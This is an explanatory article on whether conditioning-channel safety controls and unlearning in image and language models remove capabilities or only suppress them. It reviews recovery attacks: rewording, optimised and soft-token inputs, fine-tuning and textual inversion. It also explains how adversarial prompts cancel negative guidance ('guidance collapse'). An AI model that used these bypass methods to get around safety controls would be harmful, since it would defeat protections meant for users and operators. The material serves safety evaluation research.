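# Conditioning-Channel Controls: Do They Remove Capabilities or Only Suppress Them?

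## What are conditioning-channel controls, and what would it mean to remove a capability?

A generative AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that applies them to an input. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterward. The output then depends on the input and on any intervention in the computation. A conditioning-channel control is a safety measure that acts on a model's prompt, guidance signal, activations or attention without changing its weights. The main kinds are negative guidance, system prompts, activation steering and attention manipulation. Developers use them, for example, to keep an image model from producing nudity or a chatbot from giving instructions for making a weapon.

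These controls require few resources compared with retraining, and whoever runs the model can switch them off. This raises the question of whether the controls, while active, remove the unwanted capability or leave it unchanged in the weights and only keep it from showing.

### From noise to image

Diffusion models are the most common kind of image generator. During training, a program mixes a clean image x_0 with random noise ε in known proportions, x_t = α_t·x_0 + σ_t·ε, and a network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To generate an image, the sampler, which is the loop that calls the network, starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise ε̂ in the current image x_t. The sampler subtracts that prediction to get a rough estimate of the clean image, (x_t − σ_t·ε̂)/α_t, then mixes a smaller amount of the predicted noise back in and repeats the process. It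 produces a finished image after perhaps thirty steps.

Newer image models often use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (which way to move the picture, and how fast) and the sampler takes a short step along it. The difference hardly matters here because both families start from noise and repeatedly apply a learned update, as Zheng, Zheng and colleagues explain in *OPSD-Erase* (2026).

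The network uses the text prompt at every one of those steps. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The network takes these in through cross-attention, which lets one set of vectors draw information from another. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) built cross-attention into a diffusion model that works on compressed images. Each position in the half-finished picture produces a query, and each token produces a key and a value. The better a query matches a key, the more of that token's value goes to that position. The queries change as the picture takes shape, while the keys and values depend only on the text, as *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) points out.

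The attention weights therefore form a map, and *VSC* (2025) interprets each entry as the flow of information from one word to one place in the image. *A-STAR* (2023) gives the example of a prompt that names a cat and a bird, in which the map for "cat" falls roughly where the cat will appear.

### Activations and attention in a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time. Each input token becomes a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. The vectors inside the stack are the model's activations, and they exist only while the computation runs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the layers as reading from and writing to a shared stream. If h is the state of the stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes h′ = h + Attn(h) and outputs h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), so it adds to the stream rather than replacing it. The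 attention part moves information between positions in the text. The MLP, a small network that works on each position separately, transforms the information there and often supplies facts from training. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

Attention here also uses queries, keys and values, but all of them come from the text itself. Each position's query is scored against the keys of the positions it can draw on, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. So a developer's instruction at the top of the text and a user's question further down affect the next word through the same mechanism.

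### Where the four controls act

Negative guidance acts on the sampler of an image model. Most samplers use classifier-free guidance, a rule that exaggerates the difference between the network's prompted and unprompted predictions. The unprompted prediction normally comes from an empty prompt. A negative prompt replaces that empty prompt with a description of what to keep out of the picture, so the same rule pushes the image away from it. This substitution has become the default in many image tools, according to *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling* (2024). For example, a user who wants a picture of an empty street can enter "cars" as the negative prompt. Writing "no cars" in the ordinary prompt is less dependable because diffusion models have trouble with negation, according to *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts* (2024). A hosted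 service can also add its own negative prompt, such as "nudity", to every request.

The system prompt is the most familiar of the four. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) defines it as text that a developer chooses and the system adds to the context of every user's prompt. A shop might use one to instruct its chatbot to discuss only orders and returns.

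Activation steering changes a language model's internal activations while it runs. In the simplest form, an operator adds a fixed vector v to the activations h at some layer, giving h̃ = h + α·v, where α sets the strength. To find v, researchers commonly run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other. If the model refuses the prompts in one set and answers those in the other, the difference is a refusal direction. A tutoring service could add this direction to make the model refuse whenever a pupil asks for a finished essay. Other versions subtract a direction, or hold the activations along it at a set value.

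Attention manipulation changes which parts of the input affect which parts of the output. It is mostly used for purposes other than safety, such as preventing an image app that receives "a cat and a bird" from returning a cat with feathers. *AI-T2I* (2026) addresses this problem by adjusting the partly generated image at each step, so that the attention for each subject is concentrated in one place and overlaps less with the attention for the others. As a safety measure, the operator could set to zero every attention weight that links the image to the word "blood". The types of control can overlap. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025), for example, applies negative guidance inside the attention layers.

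The attention weights discussed here are activations, not trained parameters, despite the name. The model computes them afresh for each input and then discards them.

None of the four, then, changes the model in the narrow sense. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that a model is its trained parameters plus the architecture that determines how to apply them, and that a system is one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects them. By their criteria, prompts, system prompts and activations fall outside the model. So does the temperature setting, which governs how the program picks the next token, and a negative prompt seems to as well. Users interact with the deployed system, which includes both the model and the controls around it.

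### What would count as removal

Here, a capability is something that some input or small change can get the model to do, whether or not the model does it by default. Suppression means the output no longer appears in ordinary use, but the weights still hold what produces it. Removal means the weights no longer hold what the task needs, so restoring the capability takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it.

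Defining removal as "the model never does it again" fails even in the cleanest case, where developers discard the model and train a new one on data without the offending material. Researchers in unlearning, the field that tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain data, often call this the gold standard. Bogen and colleagues rightly put the phrase in quotation marks, because the new model can generalise from the data that remains. Someone could take every in-copyright picture of Spiderman out of the training set, retrain from scratch, and still get something close to Spiderman. The new model could also produce a deleted phone number, since it has plenty of other phone numbers to generalise from.

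Deciding what to delete is also difficult. A particular document can be removed from a dataset, but no single item contains "how to synthesise a toxic molecule", which a model may piece together from many individually harmless sources. The deletion has to be broad enough to remove the skill without also removing a good deal of ordinary chemistry.

Comparing the effort needed to elicit the capability from the controlled model and from a model that never had it avoids some of these difficulties. If a long, informative prompt draws the same answer from both, then the prompt supplied the capability, and its success against the controlled model is not evidence that the capability was still there. The comparison also allows for degrees of removal, which seems right. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale with three levels. The lowest is behavioural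 suppression, the next is attenuation, where the internal representations have weakened but not disappeared, and the highest is true forgetting, defined strictly as equivalence to a model retrained without the data.

Most methods called unlearning do not aim at the top of that scale. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, sorts the methods by what their designers intend. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate the knowledge itself, mainly by running training in reverse on the unwanted data (gradient ascent) or by subtracting the weight changes produced by learning a task. Suppression-intended methods restrict what the model produces, though it may still encode the material. They can act on the input, the hidden activations or the output. System prompts and activation steering fit in this second group. Negative guidance and attention manipulation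 in image models are outside the survey's scope, but they also suppress rather than remove.

A method that aims to remove a capability can end up suppressing it instead. In this taxonomy, a method that changes the weights is also not necessarily a removal method. Ren and colleagues count rejection fine-tuning as suppression, although it trains all the weights, because it only teaches the model to answer "I don't know".

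Their formal goal for an unlearning method is to bring the model's output distribution, p_u, as close as possible to that of a model retrained without the unwanted data. This is a condition on outputs, so a control could satisfy it very well without removing anything. That is why they have to rely so heavily on intention.

### The frozen-weights argument

For methods that work through the input, Ren and colleagues write the controlled model as

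p_u = P_θ(y | x, x_0)

Here x is the user's input, y is the output, x_0 is the extra text that steers the model away from the unwanted material, and θ denotes the weights. The original model is P_θ(y | x). Both expressions use the same θ, so omitting x_0 immediately restores the original model exactly, without any training.

The same reasoning applies to the other controls. Setting α to zero in activation steering, replacing the negative prompt with the empty one, or no longer editing the attention weights restores the original model. By the definition above, recovering a removed capability would take about as much training as teaching it to a fresh model, but here recovery takes no training. A run-time control, which acts while the model runs and leaves θ unchanged, therefore cannot remove a capability from the model. Establishing this requires no experiment, and no improvement in the control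 could change it. Ren and colleagues likewise write that removal "inevitably requires modifying the model parameters".

Other writers make the same distinction. In *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) describe add-on modules that suppress content from outside the base model as efficient and reversible, but say they leave the underlying parameters intact. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025), reversible suppression at run time needs only a modest addition to training. Permanent removal means deleting weights, which requires training the network to reserve one internal dimension for the unwanted concept alone. Few existing models isolate concepts this way.

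How much the argument matters in practice depends on who holds the weights. Zheng and colleagues consider image models whose weights are public, and they set aside run-time guidance as a defence because an attacker running the model at home can leave the guidance out. A customer of a hosted service can't do this, because the operator applies the control on its own machines and the customer can only send inputs.

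Removing a capability from the model is different from making it unreachable in the deployed system. Removal is a fact about θ, while unreachability means that no input x brings out the capability while the control is on. Either can hold without the other. A crude control that blanks every output makes every capability unreachable but removes none. Conversely, a user can paste the missing knowledge into the prompt of a model that truly lacks it, and the model may then perform as if it had never forgotten. Bogen and colleagues call this "ununlearning", a term they take from Shumailov and colleagues. A control can therefore be useful even if the capability is still in the weights, but a developer can't infer from clean outputs that the capability is gone from the weights. Which property a developer should care about depends on the purpose, since some legal duties concern what a model holds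 and others only what it produces.

### What the argument leaves open

For a hosted system, the main uncertainty is whether any input can elicit the capability while the control is on. The frozen-weights argument gives reason to suspect that one can, because everything needed for the unwanted output is present and only the control prevents it. But the argument does not prove that such an input exists. The worry is fairly concrete for system prompts, because the user's text shares a context with the developer's and may counteract it. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, so even a thousand failed attempts to elicit it leave some doubt.

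A developer may also try to train the control into the weights, aiming for new weights θ′ such that P_θ′(y | x), with no added text, approximates P_θ(y | x, x_0). There is then no added text to remove, and the frozen-weights argument no longer applies because the weights have changed. *OPSD-Erase* does roughly this for images. It trains the model so that each sampling step under an unsafe prompt matches the step that a frozen copy of the original takes under a safe one. Whether this turns suppression into removal is an empirical question. The training objective is to match behaviour, and a network might do that either by losing the mechanisms behind the capability or by keeping them all and learning a small change that suppresses their output.

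How the developer stores the change also matters. A LoRA adapter is a small set of trained weights added to a frozen base model. Sun and colleagues count it as part of the model, while Ren and colleagues hold that it cannot truly erase anything because the base model has not changed. Both seem right. Anyone who can detach the adapter can undo the change, just as anyone who can delete a system prompt can undo its effect. If the developer merges the adapter into the base weights and releases only the result, users can no longer simply detach it, though the merged weights may still hold the capability.

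The remaining question is how much training it takes to recover the capability. Anyone with the weights can bypass a run-time control with no training. Undoing a trained-in control could take anywhere from almost no training to as much as teaching the task from scratch, and where it falls in that range determines whether the capability was suppressed or removed. Zheng and colleagues exclude later fine-tuning from the attacks they defend against because retraining can in principle reintroduce any erased concept. That is correct, but it is also true of a model that never had the concept. The useful measurement is how many examples and how much computing recovery takes, compared with what such a model would need.

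## How can a test tell a removed capability from a hidden one?

In a recovery test, researchers change a model's inputs, activations or weights to try to restore a capability it appears to lack. A single result seldom shows whether the capability was removed or only hidden. If the test succeeds, it may have supplied the capability rather than uncovered it, and if it fails, the researchers may have missed a way of reaching a capability that is still there.

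### The kinds of test

Rewording a request requires no special access. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that simply rephrasing a question, or placing five worked examples before it, could raise accuracy on supposedly unlearned material more than tenfold.

The worked examples are a mild form of helpful context, and image models allow stronger forms. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) masked part of a picture of an erased object and had the erased model fill the gap (inpainting). They also had the original model run the first five or ten of fifty denoising steps and the erased model finish the picture. Some services let users upload a photograph, but only someone who runs the sampler can supply a half-finished picture.

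Finding an optimised input usually requires access to the weights. A program works out how small changes to the input would affect the output, and keeps adjusting the input until the unwanted output appears. The result may be a string of odd-looking tokens, which any user could type in, or a vector that matches no word (a soft token). Textual inversion, a common version for image models, learns such a vector from a few example pictures while the weights stay frozen. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) instead searches for starting noise from which the erased model reproduces a given picture, and checks that the model would plausibly start from such noise in normal use.

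Activation editing shifts the hidden vectors while the model runs, as activation steering does, but toward the capability. A related test by Lu and colleagues adds noise after each denoising step so that the picture can leave the path the erased model would normally follow. Fine-tuning trains the weights further on the missing material or something close to it. A probe is a small classifier that reads information from the activations without changing the model.

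| Test | Access | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed wording | Ordinary use | The model very probably had the capability, since rewording supplies little | Only these wordings failed |
| Helpful context | Ordinary use, sometimes the sampler | The model can use the hint, which may have supplied the answer | Some evidence of removal, since even a hint did not help |
| Optimised input | Usually the weights | Some input works, but the search may have put the answer into it | This search failed |
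| Edited activations | Running the model | The weights can produce the output from an altered state, unless the edit carried the answer | This edit failed |
| Fine-tuning | Changing the weights | The weights held much of the capability, if a model that never had it needs far more training | The best evidence of removal, if the tester tuned the training well |
| Probe | Reading activations | The information is present, whether or not the model can use it | The weights may still hold it |

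The informative tests of a run-time control change the input while the control stays on. For a trained-in control, the main test is fine-tuning.

### Putting a number on recovery

The recovered fraction expresses how much of the lost performance came back:

recovered fraction = (score after recovery − suppressed score) / (original score − suppressed score)

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, a control cuts this to 10%, and a recovery test raises it to 45%. The test has regained 35 of the 70 lost percentage points, so the recovered fraction is 50%.

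Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a slightly different measure. They fine-tune both the unlearned model and the original, then divide the unlearned model's accuracy by the original's. If fine-tuning leaves the original at 80%, the invented model has a recovery rate of 45/80, or 56%. This measure doesn't fall to zero on multiple-choice questions, because a model that knows nothing can still guess. With four options, it would get 25% right, giving it a recovery rate of 31%.

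The recovered fraction has a similar weakness. If the suppressed model refuses every question, it scores 0%. A test that only gets it to guess raises the score to 25%, which again looks like 31% recovered. Interpreting either measure requires the score of a model that lacks the knowledge.

### What a failed attack leaves open

Input tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst possible behaviour, because testers can't try every input. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are vastly more strings of twenty tokens than particles in the known universe. They propose borrowing a practice from safety engineering, where designers make a building strong enough for several times the load it should ever carry. A tester can likewise stress a model harder than its users could, by tampering with its weights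 or activations. If tampering recovers little of a capability that seems to have been removed, prompts will probably recover even less.

Researchers tested this on 65 versions of one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that had undergone various unlearning methods meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They ran five input attacks and six tampering attacks on each version and measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option biology questions used as a stand-in for weapons-related knowledge. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute also ran attacks that it had kept secret from the team building the defences. Fine-tuning did at least as well as those attacks on 60 of the 65 versions.

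Tampering therefore gives a cautious estimate of what other attacks could achieve, but not a guaranteed upper bound. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, describe fine-tuning as an upper bound on the success of other attacks, but the exceptions count against taking that literally. All 65 models also descend from the same original, and others may behave differently. The estimate is cautious only about the risk of misuse. As a test of removal, it can make a removed capability look hidden, because fine-tuning may add knowledge as well as expose it.

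A fine-tuning attack can also fail because the tester chose poor settings. Deeb and Roger examined a defence designed to resist fine-tuning, and fine-tuning overcame it after an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths.

One safeguard is to try the test on a model known to contain hidden facts. Researchers built one by training only the first half of a model's layers on randomly generated birthdays until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to stop giving the answers. The birthdays had to still be in the weights, because the layers that learned them hadn't changed. Accuracy fell to 35%, and the fine-tuning test brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore find hidden facts, though it could still miss facts that are hidden one by one in separate places.

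### When the test supplies the answer

Soft tokens are the clearest case of an attack that can succeed whether or not the model has the knowledge being tested. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, to compare three kinds of model: those never trained on it, those trained on it, and those that had then unlearned it by one of seven methods. For each question, they optimised soft tokens until the model produced the target answer. About three tokens were enough in every case. For Llama 2, the average was 3.07 in the model never trained on TOFU and between 3.06 and 3.40 in the unlearned ones. A tester who had looked only at the unlearned models would have concluded that the unlearning had failed. The same method also worked on strings of random characters, which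 almost certainly appear in no training set, and a single soft token could make a model produce 150 characters.

Ordinary tokens can carry less information, but perhaps enough to encode a test's answers. Feng and colleagues consider an earlier attack in which a string of 100 tokens raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55%. Choosing 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Specifying the right option for 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain those answers.

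This calculation shows how much information a string could hold, not what it actually held. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how it could have encoded the answers to all the rest. In a more troubling follow-up, they trained a small model on the test questions until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to optimise a string on that model. Placing the string before each question raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. But the original model may already have known some of the answers, and the string may only have elicited them.

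Fine-tuning can also teach a model to answer test questions that seem unrelated to the training questions. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. The model improved on questions about the other authors, although it can't have learned those answers from its training data. Presumably it picked up regularities in how the benchmark's questions and answers are put together.

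A partial defence is to keep what the test trains on separate from what it scores. Che and colleagues optimise each attack to work for any question, so that it can't succeed by forcing one particular answer. Deeb and Roger fine-tune on one set of facts and score the model on another, choosing facts that no one could infer from each other, such as the years of unrelated events. They choose such facts because they define an answer as removed if and only if nobody could learn anything about it from the unlearned weights. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ), Y) must be zero, where Y is the answer, θ the weights after training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. For example, if the year the World Health Organization was founded had been removed, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different had that year been 1949 instead of 1948.

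The method works better for facts than for skills, because a tester can find several hundred unrelated dates but can hardly divide the ability to write code into independent parts.

### A model that never learned it

The better remedy is to compare the suppressed model with one that never had the capability, as in the definition of removal. In the invented example, the suppressed model's score of 45% after recovery is little evidence of a hidden capability if the comparison model also reaches 45%. If the comparison model stays at 10%, the suppressed model must have retained some of the capability.

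Textual inversion needs this check because the tester guides the search with pictures of the concept that is supposed to be missing. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) used learned word embeddings to bring back concepts that seven erasure methods were meant to remove. They also ran two control experiments. In the first, they applied ordinary textual inversion to an unerased Stable Diffusion 1.4 for four film characters. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared many times in a search of LAION-5B, a large public collection of training images. Gwen Stacy appeared only a few times, and Spiderman 2099 not at all, since his film came out after the dataset. Inversion worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099. In the second experiment, they trained two small diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a set of handwritten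 digits, and left the zeros out of one model's training data. Inversion was again much worse at producing the digit that the model had never seen.

These controls make it likely that the recovered concepts came mostly from the weights. The evidence is fairly thin, though. It covers only four characters and one digit, it consists of sample pictures rather than scores, and "worse" results don't rule out that the fitted vectors supplied part of the concepts. Chen and colleagues' soft tokens produced random text, but they were fitted separately to each exact answer. Textual inversion has to capture a concept in one vector that will yield new pictures of it, which is harder and probably depends more on what is already in the weights.

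Deeb and Roger gave their fine-tuning test to a language model that had never seen the random birthdays. The model's accuracy reached 31.2% at best, not far above guessing, so it had learned very little from the test.

Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten data can also change the conclusion. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) studied image classifiers that had unlearned one class, such as one kind of animal. Without using any real images, they generated random feature inputs for the final layer. They labelled the inputs the classifier was least sure of as the forgotten class, then retrained only that layer. The class came back after several unlearning methods, but only some of those models recovered it more than a model retrained without the class did. Without that comparison, every recovery would have looked like evidence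 of hidden knowledge. *UNO* (2025) reports that, after the same number of relearning steps, its unlearned models produced less of the forgotten material than a retrained model on handwritten digits, but more on faces.

Retraining also gives different results from run to run, so *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares an unlearned model with a range of retrained models. The unlearned model's distance from the original measures how much it changed, but not whether it changed in the right way.

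The drawback is that training a model from scratch is expensive. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents related to hazardous biology. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material. This gives a yardstick for how much training it takes to teach the knowledge to a model that never had it. The models could still use the knowledge when it was supplied in the prompt.

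Invented facts make it much easier to get a control. The tester fine-tunes an existing model on them, has it unlearn them, and uses the model from before the fine-tuning as the control. The tester still has to measure how often the control answers correctly, since a model can get some answers right without having been taught them. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), a model trained on TOFU without the questions to be forgotten still correctly answered a considerable share of them. Facts added by fine-tuning may also be easier to erase, which would make the test less realistic. Two of the three unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger tested looked far more thorough on the invented birthdays than on facts from the original training.

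### Faults in the measurement

Image tests usually rely on a classifier to detect the unwanted concept, which works badly for some concepts. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, the classifier recognised a cassette player in only 6.4% of the unedited model's attempts to draw one. One erasure method cut this to 0.2%, and recovery raised it to 8.8%. The recovered fraction is 139%, but it is based on only a few images in every hundred.

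A classifier's score can also reflect parts of an image that the model didn't generate. When Lu and colleagues scored inpainting, they ran the classifier on the whole picture, including the unmasked part of the original. A model whose concept had been erased by gradient ascent scored 61.7%, although it had added little or nothing meaningful in the gap. The result also depends on the cutoff, because a strict one counts a half-recovered object as erased. The number of attempts matters too. Their added-noise test runs several times and keeps the picture that best matches the concept, which would raise any model's score, so a control needs the same number of tries.

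Multiple-choice scores are hardest to interpret near chance. Most of the methods in Che and colleagues' comparison left the model between 24% and 32% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%. Deeb and Roger, using two runs of 157 questions, estimated their uncertainty at up to 5.5 percentage points, enough to cover most of that range. The answer format can change the score far more. After one optimised prefix, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% when they took the model's most probable letter, but 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. Sampling can also hide knowledge because, as Ren and colleagues note, a model may still give a forgotten answer a high probability without ranking it first.

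A badly damaged model can look like one from which a capability was successfully erased. The most resistant method in Che and colleagues' comparison reached only 36% under the strongest tampering attack, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation, with a score of 0.12 against the original model's 0.78. Similarly, the few image models that resisted Pham and colleagues' attacks produced poor pictures even for unrelated prompts. For this reason, *TamperBench* (2026), a standard set of tampering tests for language models, reports general ability alongside harmfulness.

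Finally, a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is if the defence works differently from those the attacks were designed for. Lu and colleagues found that textual inversion succeeded only 6.3% of the time against one erasure method, STEREO, but the erased object appeared in 21.2% of images when the original model drew the first ten steps. Some of that 21.2% may have come from the half-finished picture itself. Pham and colleagues had the same problem with the two run-time controls they studied, negative prompts and a more elaborate form of guidance called Safe Latent Diffusion. Standard textual inversion failed against both, and recovered the concepts only after they rewrote its objective to account for the guidance.

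## Does negative guidance remove a concept from an image model?

Negative guidance doesn't change the weights, so it can't remove a concept from the model. It depends on the model still being able to generate the concept, because steering an image away from nudity requires the network to predict at every step what it would do if prompted for nudity. Evidence is needed to determine whether a prompt can still make the deployed system produce the concept while the guidance is on, but the formulas suggest one way this can happen.

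### From guidance to negative guidance

If p(x_t) is the distribution of images at noise level t, a well-trained network predicts the noise to be approximately ε(x_t) = −σ_t·∇log p(x_t). The gradient, called the score, points toward more probable images, so subtracting the predicted noise moves the image in that direction.

Suppose the picture should fit a prompt y more closely than a typical training image with that caption would. The sampler can then aim for images in proportion to p(x_t)·p(y | x_t)^s, where the guidance scale s sets how much the fit counts. The score of this distribution is

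∇log p(x_t) + s·∇log p(y | x_t)

The second term seems to call for a classifier that judges how well a noisy image fits the prompt, and earlier methods trained one. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, did without it by training the generative model both with and without prompts. Bayes' rule then supplies the missing term, as *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* (2022) sets out:

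∇log p(y | x_t) = ∇log p(x_t | y) − ∇log p(x_t)

Substituting this and multiplying through by −σ_t gives the rule for classifier-free guidance,

ε̂ = ε_∅ + s(ε_p − ε_∅)

where ε_∅ is the unprompted prediction and ε_p the prompted one. At s = 0 the sampler ignores the prompt, and at s = 1 it uses the prompted prediction as it stands. Above 1, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, it also moves away from the unprompted prediction. A common default is 7.5.

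Standard negative prompting puts the prediction for the negative prompt, ε_np, in both places where ε_∅ stood:

ε̂ = ε_np + s(ε_p − ε_np)

With a guidance scale of s = 7.5, the combined noise prediction is 7.5·ε_p − 6.5·ε_np, which steers sampling toward images that are probable under the user's prompt and improbable under the negative prompt.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

An early version built for safety appeared in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), which also documented a significant amount of inappropriate content from Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model. The method keeps ordinary guidance and subtracts a safety term γ inside the brackets:

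ε̂ = ε_∅ + s(ε_p − ε_∅ − γ)

The term γ is a multiple of ε_S − ε_∅, the direction toward an unwanted concept S. The multiplier varies across the elements of the image and is zero wherever the prompted prediction exceeds the prediction for S by more than a threshold. The sampler therefore intervenes mainly where the prompt seems to be pushing the image toward S. A momentum term carries part of each correction into later steps.

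The method has four settings, from Weak to Max. Stronger settings suppress more and also change more of the picture. Pham and colleagues found that Max could completely change what an image showed.

### How a prompt can cancel the guidance

Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, describe a weakness of the standard rule that they call guidance collapse. Let δ = ‖ε_p − ε_np‖ be the gap between the prediction for the user's prompt and the prediction for the negative prompt. Subtracting ε_np from both sides of the rule gives

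ε̂ − ε_np = s(ε_p − ε_np)

and taking lengths gives

‖ε̂ − ε_np‖ = sδ

The left side is how far the guidance pushes the final prediction away from the concept. It shrinks in proportion to δ, and at δ = 0 the sampler follows the negative prompt's prediction, which is the prediction for the concept the operator wanted to avoid. A prompt can cause this without naming the concept if it makes the network predict nearly the same noise as the negative prompt does.

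One dimension is enough to see the effect. Let the unprompted prediction be 0, the negative prompt's prediction 4 and the attacker's 4.1, with s = 7.5. Standard negative prompting gives 4 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 4.75, close to the concept's own value. The remedy that Jain and colleagues propose is to start from the unprompted prediction instead:

ε̂ = ε_∅ + s(ε_p − ε_np)

This gives 0 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.75. The push is equally weak in both cases, but now the sampler defaults to what it would do without a prompt.

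The same example also shows that collapse doesn't undo all of negative prompting's effect. With no negative prompt, ordinary guidance would have given 7.5 × 4.1 = 30.75. Negative prompting has cancelled that exaggeration, leaving roughly the model's unexaggerated prediction for the concept. This may partly explain why negative prompting still stops many attacks.

Raising s doesn't help. On one set of adversarial prompts, worded to bring out nudity without plainly asking for it, raising s from 7.5 to 20 increased the attack success rate from 28.4% to 49.5%. It also made ordinary pictures worse. The gap is rarely exactly zero, and a larger s also amplifies whatever else the attacker's prompt contains.

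Jain and colleagues measured the gap at each denoising step to see whether real attacks close it. The gap fell below 1.0 at 39% of steps for adversarial prompts and 10% for benign ones. Adversarial prompts therefore produce small gaps more often, but most of their steps stay above 1.0.

The full method, TraSCE, adds a second step. When the two predictions are already close, it adjusts the half-finished picture to bring them closer, taking a gradient step on the loss −exp(−δ²/2σ²), where σ here sets how small the gap must be before the step has much effect. This causes the collapse deliberately, because with the new starting point collapse leads to the unprompted prediction. Generating a picture takes 14.3 seconds instead of 5.5.

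Each component helps. On the shortest prompts in one attack set, standard negative prompting let through 34.7%, the new starting point alone 11.6%, and both together 2.1%. But adding the nudge to the *standard* rule also cut the rate, to 13.8%, although closing the gap under that rule should bring the sampler nearer the concept. Guidance collapse is a real property of the formula, but it can't fully explain why attacks succeed or why TraSCE stops them.

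### Results against known attacks

Jain and colleagues assume an attacker who can send any prompt but never sees the model's weights. They used four published collections of adversarial prompts. Ring-A-Bell (95 prompts at each of three lengths) and MMA-Diffusion (1,000) were made without the target's weights, while P4D (151) and UnlearnDiffAtk (142) came from searches that used weights. An attack counts as successful if NudeNet, an automatic detector, finds nudity in the image.

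The table gives success rates in percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column gives FID, which measures how much ordinary generated images differ statistically from real ones; lower is better.

| Method | Changes weights | Ring-A-Bell (16 tokens) | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 93.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 69.7 | 16.7 |
| Negative prompting | No | 34.7 | 44.4 | 24.0 | 7.8 | 18.3 |
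| Safe Latent Diffusion, Medium | No | 91.6 | 65.7 | 68.2 | 33.1 | 21.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | No | 42.1 | 52.1 | 35.8 | 9.2 | 28.8 |
| TraSCE | No | 2.1 | 16.6 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 17.4 |
| ESD | Yes | 35.8 | 12.7 | 9.3 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| UCE | Yes | 12.6 | 17.7 | 29.9 | 9.9 | 18.0 |
| RECE | Yes | 5.3 | 13.3 | 21.8 | 5.6 | 17.7 |
| MACE | Yes | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 16.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.8 |

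Plain negative prompting did better than the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion on all four collections and did much less damage to ordinary pictures. Changing the weights did not always give a better score. ESD, which trains negative guidance into the weights, let through about as many of the short Ring-A-Bell prompts as negative prompting did, and TraSCE did better than UCE on every collection. But the lowest rates came from MACE and AdvUnlearn, which both change the weights.

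These prompt collections are fixed. Nobody reworked them to get past TraSCE, and P4D's prompts came from an attack on ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion. A low rate therefore shows only that old attacks don't carry over to a new defence, and an attacker who searched for prompts with TraSCE switched on might do much better. But any rate above zero means that ordinary text can still reach the concept.

The protection is much weaker against violence. On 750 Ring-A-Bell prompts, the unprotected model produced violent pictures 99.6% of the time. Negative prompting reduced this only to 94.8%, while TraSCE reduced it to 50.0%. Safe Latent Diffusion at Max reached 40.4%, but lowered image quality, as it usually does. The weight edits also did poorly, with ESD at 86.0% and UCE at 89.8%. Jain and colleagues treat these figures as rough indications because violence is loosely defined and the detector is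 noisy. The negative prompt was also just "violence, blood", which omits many kinds of violence.

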